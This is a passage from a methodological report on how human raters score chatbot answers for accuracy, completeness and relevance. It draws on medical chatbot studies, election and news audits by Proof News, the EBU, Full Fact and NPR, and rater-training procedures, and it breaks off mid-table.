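Some researchers reused the Vanderbilt scales almost word for word. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2025), two physicians used both scales but judged the answers against a published guideline rather than by expertise alone.

The anaesthesiology study scored accuracy and completeness separately but compared the answers with textbook or expert teaching. On each dimension, raters found 22 of 30 longer answers comparable to that standard. They also noticed that when asked about guidelines for difficult airways, the chatbot gave another country's guidelines. Such an answer may be accurate and complete but useless to the trainee, and a form without a relevance score has no obvious place to record that.

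Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) added the missing scale in *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*. They collected 30 questions that families ask about pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone, and put them to five chatbots in Chinese, with a limit of 300 characters per answer. Six surgeons from three hospitals scored all 150 answers on three six-point scales.

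| Score | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely inaccurate, serious errors | Barely addresses the question | Does not address the question |
| 2 | Several obvious errors | Most key information missing | Mostly unrelated |
| 3 | Important errors | Several important points missing | Much off-topic content |
| 4 | Only a few errors | Some important information missing | Some unnecessary information |
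| 5 | Minor flaws | Only minor information missing | Almost nothing irrelevant |
| 6 | No evident errors | All key information covered | Everything addresses the question |

On these scales, the good pasta answer would score 6 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Padding it with details about semolina would lower only its relevance score, and leaving out the remedy would lower only its completeness score. The accuracy labels are less tidy because they mix the number of errors with their seriousness. An answer with one important error would score 3, below an answer with a few small ones.

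The procedure was also stricter than Vanderbilt's. The researchers listed the key points for each question in advance, hid the chatbots' names and presented the answers in random order. Every chatbot averaged more than 4.9 out of 6 on every dimension, but their ranking changed between dimensions. Claude had the highest averages for accuracy (5.39) and completeness (5.22), and DeepSeek had the highest for relevance (5.42). Qwen averaged 4.94 for relevance, at least 0.33 below every other chatbot, although its completeness scores didn't differ significantly from any other chatbot's. Without the relevance scale, the surgeons could not have recorded that difference. But the gaps are small, and the six surgeons agreed only moderately.

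Accuracy scores have clustered near the top of the scale in other recent work. *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (2026) tested a purpose-built chatbot against general ones on ten questions about narrowed arteries. Median accuracy scores were mostly 4, the highest possible, and the chatbots didn't differ significantly in accuracy on any question. But they differed in completeness on eight of the ten, and the purpose-built chatbot was less complete than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

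### When "accuracy" includes everything else

Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026) define accuracy much more broadly in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*. Three dentists scored four chatbots' answers to 33 patients' questions in Turkish. Their five-point scale for "clinical accuracy" covered scientific correctness, clinical appropriateness, completeness and safety. An answer scored 5 only if it was correct, sufficiently comprehensive and unlikely to mislead or harm the patient.

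A dentist may well want a score that combines all of that, but the score is misleading if read as a measure of truth. An answer can get a 3 because it leaves out something clinically relevant, even if every statement in it is true. A complete answer can also get a 3 if it gives a recommendation that needs substantial clarification. Completeness also counts towards the study's separate score for overall quality, so one omission can lower both scores.

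*Accuracy* can also mean two things within a single study. Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, found no accepted standard for evaluating chatbots' medical advice and wrote their own form with eight scores. Five emergency physicians estimated what percentage of each answer was correct, and separately counted its major and minor errors. The ten medical conditions ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, from most to least accurately answered, although the measures could have differed because one dangerous sentence in a long answer barely changes the percentage.

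Yau and colleagues also sorted the omissions into three types. Some answers lacked a specific piece of advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Others didn't explain which symptoms require a doctor, and some failed to mention a life-threatening possibility, such as pregnancy as the cause of heavy bleeding. Knowing the type of omission is much more useful for improving the answers than a completeness score of 2. But for the main comparison, the researchers reduced each five-point rating to "best" or "not best", so an answer with one small gap counted the same as one that missed a life-threatening possibility.

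Raters can also flag faults without using a scale at all. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* (2026), a study of advice about an inflammation of children's blood vessels, reviewers flagged clinically relevant omissions in 16 of 96 answers and outdated advice in two others. No answer had both faults, so the two flags picked out different problems. (OpenAI's HealthBench goes further, with a checklist written by physicians for each conversation.)

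Flags can still be hard to apply. The researchers later revised their omission flags, removing 12 of what must have been 13 and adding 15, for a total of 16. The proportion of answers flagged for an omission hardly changed, from 14% to 17%, but almost all of the flagged answers were different.

### What happens when the scores are averaged

Many researchers want a ranking, and the easiest way to get one from several scores is to average them. Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, did this for five chatbots and 15 questions. Two raters compared each answer with a reference answer that the team had agreed on beforehand. Accuracy *a* ran from 0 (completely incorrect) to 2 (completely correct). Completeness *c* ran from 1 to 3 with the same three categories as at Vanderbilt. The researchers converted both to a scale of 0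 to 100 and took the average:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(100 \times \frac{a}{2} + 100 \times \frac{c-1}{2}\right)$$

Gemini came last with a combined score of 53.3, the average of 66.7 for accuracy and 40 for completeness. The raters judged 12 of its 15 answers adequate, meaning that they covered every essential point, and three incomplete. Its completeness score was still only 40 out of 100 because an "adequate" rating converts to 50. A chatbot that answered every question correctly and covered all the essential points but nothing more would get a combined score of 75.

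The pasta answers show what else can go wrong.

| Answer | Accuracy (0–2) | Completeness (1–3) | Combined (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2 | 75 |
| False figure | 1 | 3 | 75 |
| Partial | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The answer with the false boiling point loses accuracy points for the error. But the boiling point is also an extra detail, so a rater could reasonably give the answer a 3 for completeness, which ties it with the good answer. The partial answer contains no false statement but scores far lower, because Alshahrani and colleagues' definition of "completely correct" requires all the essential points. It therefore loses points on both scales for leaving out the remedy.

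The same overlap affects another of the study's measures. Alshahrani and colleagues called an answer acceptable if it was completely correct and at least adequate in completeness. Setting a minimum for each dimension is better than averaging, because extra detail can't make up for an error. But the completeness requirement changed nothing here. For every chatbot, the percentage of acceptable answers equals the percentage of completely correct ones, from 33% for Gemini to 93% for Claude.

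Averaging didn't change the ranking in this case, because the five chatbots came in the same order on both dimensions. In the pectus excavatum study the order differed between dimensions, so a ranking would depend on how much weight the researchers gave to relevance.

Ispir and colleagues did not calculate a combined score because, they argued, nobody has validated a set of weights, and in an average a high readability score can offset bad advice. The argument is sound, but it also applies to their accuracy score, for which each dentist had to weigh correctness against completeness and safety without recording the weights.

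The researchers checked whether any chatbot was at least as good as another on all five measures and better on at least one, rather than averaging the measures. No chatbot met this standard. Gemini had the highest average on four measures but the lowest for readability. This method needs no weights, but a trivial difference can decide the result. DeepSeek beat Grok on four measures and failed the test only because Grok scored 56.6 for readability against DeepSeek's 56.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

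### What reviewers found, and the QUEST framework

Two reviews show how common the weaknesses of these studies are. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) examined 137 studies found in October 2023, including the one from Vanderbilt.

| What the researchers reported | Share of 137 studies |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | 71% |
| Judging answers without a reference source | 65% |
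| Judging answers against clinical guidelines | 15% |
| Training raters or standardising the procedure | 13% |
| Blinding | 12% |
| Presenting answers in random order | 0% |

These figures cover only what the papers reported, so some teams may have trained their raters without mentioning it, but readers can't assume they did. When a paper doesn't give the number of raters, an average of 5.5 could be one doctor's opinion or the agreed view of ten. Fewer than half of the studies published the chatbot's answers in full, so in most cases nobody else can rescore them.

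Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies that covered a wider range of medical tasks. Most had 20 or fewer raters and 100 or fewer answers. Studies of tools that help clinicians make decisions had a median of two raters, the lowest for any use, although mistakes there can be especially dangerous. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters are harder to find and more expensive for this work. Of the 142 studies, 29% explicitly reported blinding and 56% gave no information about it. Few included a checklist for raters, and it was often unclear whether raters had received training or examples.

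The reviewers also found that researchers used many names for similar things. They sorted these into 17 dimensions under five principles, whose initials spell QUEST:

- Quality of information: accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement and usefulness.
- Understanding and reasoning: understanding and logical reasoning.
- Expression style and persona: clarity and empathy.
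- Safety and harm: bias, harm, self-awareness, and fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.
- Trust and confidence: trust and satisfaction.

Tam and colleagues define accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness much as this report defines accuracy, relevance and completeness, and Shi and colleagues' definitions closely resemble theirs. Tam and colleagues also recommend that evaluators define every point on a scale for the raters and hide whether a person or a model wrote each answer. Their framework covers evaluation from planning through rating and adjudication (settling the raters' disagreements) to a final review of the scores.

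The list is drawn from what earlier researchers had measured, so it includes the overlaps between their dimensions. Tam and colleagues place "omission" among the concepts related to accuracy, although a missing fact fits more naturally under comprehensiveness. They define agreement partly as coherence with established facts, so the false boiling point in the pasta answer could lower the scores for both accuracy and agreement, and for fabrication too if the rater thinks the chatbot made the number up. An evaluator who used all 17 dimensions might then count a single error three times.

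Researchers choose which QUEST dimensions to use. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), five experts scored advice on bone stress injuries on seven dimensions based on QUEST, without knowing which model had written each answer. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3* (2026), on weight-loss surgery, used QUEST mainly to list what its accuracy ratings had not covered, including clarity and harm.

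CHART is a guideline for reporting these studies. According to the summary in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026), researchers should keep the answers and report the exact model, how they developed and entered the questions, what reference they judged the answers against, and whether any answer was potentially harmful. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026), on diabetic kidney disease, includes a completed CHART checklist. Ispir and colleagues, writing in the same month, acknowledged that they had no reference answers, no formal blinding and no independent person to settle disagreements. They decided not to write reference answers afterwards because they had already seen the chatbots' answers and might have fitted the references to them.

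## Audits of election and news answers

Journalists, fact-checkers and campaign groups also test chatbots, usually on elections or current events. Most of the medical panels awarded points for quality, but these auditors mostly flag faults. A rater might flag an answer as inaccurate or incomplete, for example, and the auditors publish the percentage of answers with each flag. These percentages are easy to understand, but they depend on which questions the auditors chose and how serious a fault must be to be flagged.

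### Voting on 130 election answers

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials, journalists and AI and election experts. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, nine teams of two to six people read answers on a shared screen from five AI models, all long since replaced. The questions covered registration, voting and ballot counting, mostly in places that team members knew, and none were trick questions. The teams checked facts, discussed each answer and voted on four possible flags.

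| Flag | What earned it | Share of 130 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | Untrue or misleading information | 50% |
| Harmful | Encouraging harmful activity, getting in the way of someone's rights, or damaging a reputation with falsehoods | 40% |
| Incomplete | No meaningful response to the question, or gaps important enough to mislead | 38% |
| Biased | Stereotypes, favouring one group, withholding information to a group's disadvantage, or a political preference that goes beyond the facts | 13% |

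An answer counted as flagged only if most of the team's voters agreed. If a team of four split two to two, the answer was not flagged. The organisers also tried counting individual votes. The majority rule gave the lowest rates of flagged answers, but the overall conclusions were the same either way.

The flags overlap, so adding up the percentages would count some faults twice. A false registration deadline, for example, is both inaccurate and harmful, because it could keep someone from voting. Proof News found that votes for "harmful" often came from inaccuracies like this.

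Relevance had no flag of its own. An answer that missed the question counted as incomplete, as the semolina answer to the pasta question would. Padding earned no flag unless it contained an error, but it gives a model more chances to make one, and one error can be enough to flag the whole answer. If every statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that an answer with $n$ statements contains at least one false one is

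$$1 - 0.95^n$$

That comes to 23% for five statements and 64% for twenty. This may partly explain why the teams rated shorter answers as more accurate.

The teams had particular trouble with "biased", and their comments showed that they understood it in very different ways. One model answered a question about California as if it came from a Spanish speaker. Other models recommended outside websites that some people might consider partisan. The rate of 13% could mean that few answers were biased, or that team members rarely agreed on which ones were.

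Proof News acknowledges several other weaknesses. The screen showed the models' names and always listed their answers in the same order, so a rater's opinion of a company, or tiredness by the fifth answer, could have affected the votes. Some teams were stricter than others. The questions weren't a representative sample of what voters ask, and there were only 26 of them, so GPT-4's inaccuracy rate of 19%, the lowest of the five models, amounts to five answers. Team members also voted in front of one another after a discussion, so their agreement is poor evidence that they would have reached the same verdicts separately.

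Four of the five companies replied. Meta called the results "meaningless" because the organisers had used the developers' interface to its Llama 2 model instead of Meta AI, its public chatbot. Google also noted that the test hadn't used its consumer app. Anthropic said it would try sending people with election questions to a nonpartisan voting guide, and OpenAI sent a general statement about its work on elections. Meta's objection limits what the results show about its chatbot, but other companies could build products on Llama 2, so the model's errors could still reach voters.

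### A median of 3 on the wrong scale

The organisers decided to judge accuracy and completeness separately partly because of the Vanderbilt study of medical answers, but they misread its results. The doctors in that study rated completeness on a three-point scale, so their median of 3 was the top score. The organisers wrote that the median was on the same six-point scale as accuracy, and that the doctors had found the answers only "marginally complete".

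The misreading turned a top mark into one below the middle of the scale, which shows that readers need to know the scale to interpret a score. It didn't affect the election results, because the teams voted yes or no.

Converting both scores to percentages would have prevented this mistake, but it wouldn't have made the scales equivalent. The good pasta answer, for example, would get the middle mark (50%) on the Vanderbilt completeness scale but the top mark (100%) on the scale surgeons used for answers about sunken breastbones. To compare two completeness scores, a reader needs to know what each scale requires for the top mark.

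### The BBC and EBU study of news answers

In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. It then repeated the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part in the second study, which covered 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results.

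Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the main figures cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

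Journalists rated each answer on five criteria without knowing which assistant had written it. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with significant issues |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotations are correct | 20% |
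| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information and perspectives to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which | 6% |
| Editorialising | Whether the assistant adds opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's content |
| Any of these | | 45% |

For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could. This resembles the materiality test that auditors apply to company accounts, and it too calls for judgement. In one answer, ChatGPT said that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime, when in fact they had begun the new investigation while the appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer considered this materially inaccurate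 and unfair to the police, but another rater might have considered the order of events a minor detail.

The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, not just inaccuracy. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and many of the others in the 45% had bad sourcing or none. Gemini accounts for much of the total, because 76% of its answers had a significant issue, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

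Gemini's main problem was sourcing, where 72% of its answers had a significant issue. It did better than the others on general factual accuracy, which excluded quotations, with significant issues in 14% of its answers compared with 16% to 20% of theirs. Readers who saw only the combined figures would probably conclude that Gemini got its facts wrong most often.

Copilot had significant issues with context in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot's answers were the shortest. In the election test, shorter answers had tended to look better because raters found fewer errors in them. An evaluator who scores only accuracy will therefore tend to favour shorter answers, and one who scores only completeness will tend to favour longer ones.

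### How the EBU checked its raters

In all, 271 journalists rated the answers. Before they started, coordinators at each broadcaster briefed them using written and video material from the central team. The material included definitions and, for every criterion, examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues.

Afterwards, each broadcaster's project team checked every "significant" rating to see whether the journalist had given clear evidence and classified the problem correctly. To settle inconsistencies, they compared similar cases and, if necessary, consulted the journalist and the central team. The central team then reviewed the data again.

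The team's detailed check covered "significant" ratings, so it could catch journalists who had exaggerated a small problem but would usually miss those who had overlooked a serious error and chosen "no issues". The 45% may therefore be too low if journalists overlooked serious errors more often than they exaggerated small ones.

The EBU reported no agreement statistic, such as kappa or alpha, and described no exercise in which two journalists independently rated the same answer. The results suggest that such an exercise would have been worthwhile, because the rates varied more between broadcasters than would be expected by chance. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and for accuracy alone from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers to the shared questions, so if the true rate of significant issues were 45% everywhere,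 about 95% of broadcasters would fall between 36% and 54%.

Chance alone cannot explain the spread. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or had fewer sources to draw on. The EBU acknowledged that journalists may also have interpreted the ratings differently, despite the briefings. These explanations cannot be separated because each broadcaster rated only the answers it had collected. If every broadcaster had also rated the same 20 answers, translated where necessary, the EBU could have estimated how much of the spread came from some raters being stricter than others.

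The raters also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were supposed to use. They had the expertise to spot a distorted story, but also an interest in showing that assistants distort the news. The Decoder, in *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, suggested that the BBC add independent reviewers and measure how often people make similar mistakes. Without a human error rate, we can't tell whether 20% is worse than the rate for people summarising the news in a hurry.

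### Where missing information goes

Alongside the study, the BBC and EBU published a guide to the faults their journalists had found, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Its "providing context" category includes omitted facts, omitted viewpoints and irrelevant information. Wang and Strong, who surveyed data users, had also put completeness and relevance in one "contextual" category.

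Correcting an answer that omits a fact means adding text, while correcting one with irrelevant material means cutting it. When a Ukrainian broadcaster asked why people in eastern Germany vote for the AfD party, ChatGPT responded with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. If it had explained the vote fully and then recommended some restaurants, that fault would still have been in the same toolkit category as a missing fact.

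The rating form was narrower than the toolkit. Journalists used it to rate whether an answer gave *enough* context, so they had no obvious reason to mark down an answer for giving too much. The 14% therefore mainly measures incompleteness.

Omissions can also be hard to separate from errors. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The toolkit classes this as an omission because ChatGPT left out the 29. A rater could just as reasonably call it an inaccuracy, because ChatGPT described all 219 events as analysed.

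Other auditors recorded omissions under headings other than completeness. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study with experts from 15 countries, raters scored "balance" from 1 to 5 and lowered the score for motivated omission. The AI Democracy Projects had a flag for incomplete answers, but a team could also vote "biased" if an answer withheld information to a group's disadvantage. An audit may therefore report few incomplete answers because its raters recorded missing information under another heading.

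### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a series of audits in 2026 with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact prepared benchmark answers, and its staff assessed the chatbots' responses by hand on five criteria:

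- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current.
- Consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

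Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

Several also presented rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Full Fact described this as leaving out caveats that an accurate answer needs. The EBU's toolkit lists a similar fault, inaccurate scope, under accuracy. The five criteria do not include completeness, so a missing caveat has to count against one of them.

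Repeating the questions daily is the most useful part of the design, because only repetition can reveal that a chatbot's answers are right on some days and wrong on others. A chatbot that is right on six days out of seven is right 86% of the time, but a person who asks on the seventh day gets a wrong answer and has no way of knowing it. Repetition doesn't widen the range of subjects, however, and 22 questions is still a small number.

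### The NPR and NewsGuard test

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("Did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("Why did this happen?"). In July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots.

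NPR then compared each answer with NewsGuard's fact-checks and asked:

- Did it open with a correct yes or no or, for a question that assumed the story was true, by challenging the assumption?
- Did any part of it accurately analyse the claim or its sources?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a "debunk" if it got three yeses, a "complete fail" if it got three noes, and "muddled" if it got a mix. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

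Unlike most accuracy scales, this rule takes into account where information appears. In one answer, Meta AI repeated a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count the answer as a debunk, and many readers would have stopped before reaching the warning.

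NPR checked the central claims rather than every sentence, so it could miss a wrong date or name in an answer that debunked a story. It also did not score completeness.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant result repeated the story uncritically, so a page with nine misleading links and one fact-check would pass. Even by this lenient standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often.

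Google disagreed with the method, arguing that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links and that questions like these are rare in normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its AI services base their answers on search results. The failed searches that NPR had shared with Microsoft stopped producing AI summaries. Anthropic said it welcomed independent feedback, OpenAI pointed to its published rules for how its models should behave, and Meta described its safeguards.

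### Moving the threshold

The EBU figure of 45% counts only answers with a significant issue. Using the same journalists' ratings but also counting answers with "some issues" would raise the figure to 81%. For context alone, it would rise from 14% to 45%.

A study of American voting questions shows the same effect. The Dewey Square Group carried it out for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on it. In October 2026, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

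Auditors also have to decide how to count answers that repeat a false claim but include a warning. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian disinformation network and labelled each answer as no misinformation, misinformation, or repetition with a warning. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that, across 570 prompts, the chatbots repeated a false story 152 times without a warning and 29 times with one. NewsGuard's headline rate of about 32% includes both.

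| Audit | Narrower definition of a fault | Wider definition of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | 45%: significant issues | 81%: any issue |
| Voting questions, 2026 | 5.9%: could mislead a voter | 13.9%: any outdated or inaccurate information |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 27%: false story with no warning | 32%: false story, with or without a warning |

Refusals can change a rate even more. In the same NewsGuard test, chatbots declined to answer 144 times, and NewsGuard counted those responses as free of misinformation. That is correct, but the responses were no help to a person who wanted to know whether a story was true. Excluding refusals, the chatbots repeated a false story in 42% of their answers.

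How auditors count refusals affects comparisons between years. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's tests of news questions rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among questions the chatbots answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. The share of responses that neither refused nor repeated a false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

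Awarding points avoids choosing a single threshold, but the total can hide inaccuracy. Researchers at Which?, a British consumer organisation, gave answers to personal finance questions up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. An answer with no points for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 80 out of 100. If inaccurate answers were flagged instead, readers would at least know that this one contained an error.

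### Choosing the questions

The choice of questions can matter as much as the threshold. In the EBU study, with sourcing problems excluded, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A set of 30 questions like the first would have produced a very different headline figure.

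The BBC's apparent progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. Among the answers it rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. But the second study required many broadcasters to coordinate, so the organisers chose its questions further in advance. Those questions probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. On the other hand, the first study used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used free ones. The improvement may be real, but these two studies can't show how large it was.

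Full Fact's benchmark consisted mostly of ordinary civic questions, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods when answering the sensitive ones. In a separate analysis, Full Fact examined what chatbots said about misleading images and claims already circulating online, and found several cases of misinformation. The two results are compatible, since a chatbot can give the correct rules on voter ID and still misidentify a video.

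Google was therefore right that NPR's questions don't represent normal use, and the results don't measure what share of all chatbot answers spread propaganda. But NPR had to ask specifically about planted stories to learn how chatbots handle them, because a random sample of everyday questions would include hardly any on that subject.

These differences are seldom explained in headlines. In the same week that NPR reported the 13.9% figure for voting questions, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported error rates of up to 48% for basic information in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. The 13.9% figure is an average over seven chatbots, while 48% is the highest rate in its review. A voter guide also probably contains more facts than an answer about a registration deadline, so it has more room for errors.

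## How raters are trained, and what experiments on training show

The journalists who rated news answers for the EBU started with a briefing and worked examples, which is more than most raters get. The medical chatbot studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed seldom reported any training. A few teams have given their raters much more training, and psychologists have tested rater training in experiments, mostly with people who rate employees' job performance.

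### A training procedure from start to finish

Suppose a team wants ten people to score 2,000 answers about cooking for accuracy, completeness and relevance. It must first choose them. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recruited 32 people, all with at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field, to rate answers about climate change. School physics is probably enough to rate answers to the question about pasta in the mountains, but knowledge alone doesn't make a good rater. A physicist may skim the question and miss the part about what a cook can do.

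The team then writes a definition for each point on each scale. Definitions alone may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, found that a written list of benchmarks was insufficient for at least some raters and suggested that discussion and examples might help them. Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching raters to see*, a paper on assessment in medical education, that "a rubric does not do the seeing for you". Each definition therefore needs a scored example.

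| Accuracy | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing false | Water boils at a lower temperature at altitude because air pressure is lower, so boil the pasta for longer. |
| 4 | A slip too small to mislead the reader | The same answer, adding that water boils at 88 °C at 3,000 metres (the true figure is about 90 °C) |
| 3 | One error that could mislead the reader | The same answer, but with 60 °C |
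| 2 | Either the explanation or the advice is wrong | Thin air lacks the oxygen to heat water properly, so boil the pasta for longer. |
| 1 | Both are wrong | Water boils at a higher temperature in thin air, so take the pasta off the heat early. |

Raters need separate training examples for completeness and relevance. The most useful examples are good on one dimension and poor on another, such as an accurate answer that leaves out the remedy. If every example is good or bad in all respects, raters get no practice in telling the dimensions apart.

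Next, raters work alone to score a practice set of perhaps twenty answers, then see the team's scores and the reasons for them. Setnik and colleagues recommend starting with short fragments and immediate feedback before realistic cases. For the cooking project, raters could score single sentences on the first day and whole answers on the second. Bulian and colleagues used a tutorial with four examples of increasing difficulty, each with one main fault. Raters who missed the fault got a hint and couldn't continue until they identified it.

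Raters get no hints in a qualification test. Bulian and colleagues built theirs from three realistic answers, each with at least one major flaw. Raters gained points for faults they found, and lost points for faults they missed or reported wrongly. Without the penalty for false alarms, someone could pass by objecting to everything. The researchers set the pass mark using an early group of raters whose ability they already knew. With only three answers, though, a candidate could pass because the questions happened to suit them.

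Raters who pass then score the same new answers independently and compare results, a step called calibration. Setnik and colleagues recommend that an expert lead this discussion, and that raters separate what they observed from what they inferred. "The answer doesn't mention a pressure cooker" is an observation, while "the writer doesn't know much about cooking" is an inference. Raters should record their scores before they talk, because otherwise the team can't tell whether they agreed or followed the most confident person.

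After training, two people score some of the answers, and the team needs a rule for settling their disagreements (adjudication). The two raters can discuss the answer, or a third rater can decide. Either way, the team should keep the original scores so that it can still measure agreement.

The team can also hide answers with known scores among the ordinary ones. With 200 answers per rater and one check in every 20, each rater gets only ten checks. A rater who normally matches the known score nine times out of ten will miss at least three of the ten about 7% of the time. In a team of ten such raters, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will do that badly. A poor result is therefore a reason to look at the rater's other scores, but not to dismiss the rater.

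Finally, everyone rescores some early answers a few weeks later. If all ten raters gradually become stricter, they will still agree with each other, but an answer that earned a 4 in the first week will earn a 3 in the sixth.

### One answer scored 3 and 5

According to *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)*, ChatGPT's teaching material often included information that nobody had asked for. The anaesthesiologists who rated the material were unsure how to score errors in this extra information, and their instructions hadn't settled the question.

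The same problem could come up with this answer to the pasta question:

> Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. Boil it for longer or use a pressure cooker. Dried pasta keeps for only a month, even in a dry cupboard.

The last sentence is false, since dried pasta keeps for a year or more. Anna gives the answer a 3 for accuracy because the error could lead someone to throw away good food. Ben gives it a 5 because the part that answers the question is true, and he has already taken a point off relevance for the last sentence. Both can defend their scores using the definitions in the table, which don't specify whether an error has to mislead the reader about the subject of the question.

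They settle it with a more precise rule: "Check every factual statement, including those that don't answer the question. If the only errors are in unrequested material, the accuracy score is 4. Score the unrequested material separately under relevance." The answer gets a 4 for accuracy and keeps Ben's lower relevance score. The team adds the answer to the instructions as an example and rescores any earlier answers that the new rule affects.

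Anna and Ben agreed about the facts from the start, but they needed to decide what the score should mean. The opposite decision would have made them just as consistent, and it would suit some projects better. A company that sells a cooking assistant may want to know about every false sentence, while a researcher comparing explanations of boiling may not care about shelf life. The rule would also give a 4 to an answer with a dangerous error in material that nobody requested, such as bad advice on canning meat. That score is far too generous, and Anna and Ben will probably disagree about such cases next.

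### What experiments on rater training found

Frame-of-reference training uses scored examples to teach raters a shared standard. John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed it in 1981 for managers who appraise staff. In a typical session, a trainer explains each dimension and describes behaviour at different levels. Trainees rate an employee in a practice video, compare their ratings, and hear what score the employee should have received on each dimension and why.

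Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed experiments on this method and three others.

| Method | What raters learn | Equivalent for pasta answers |
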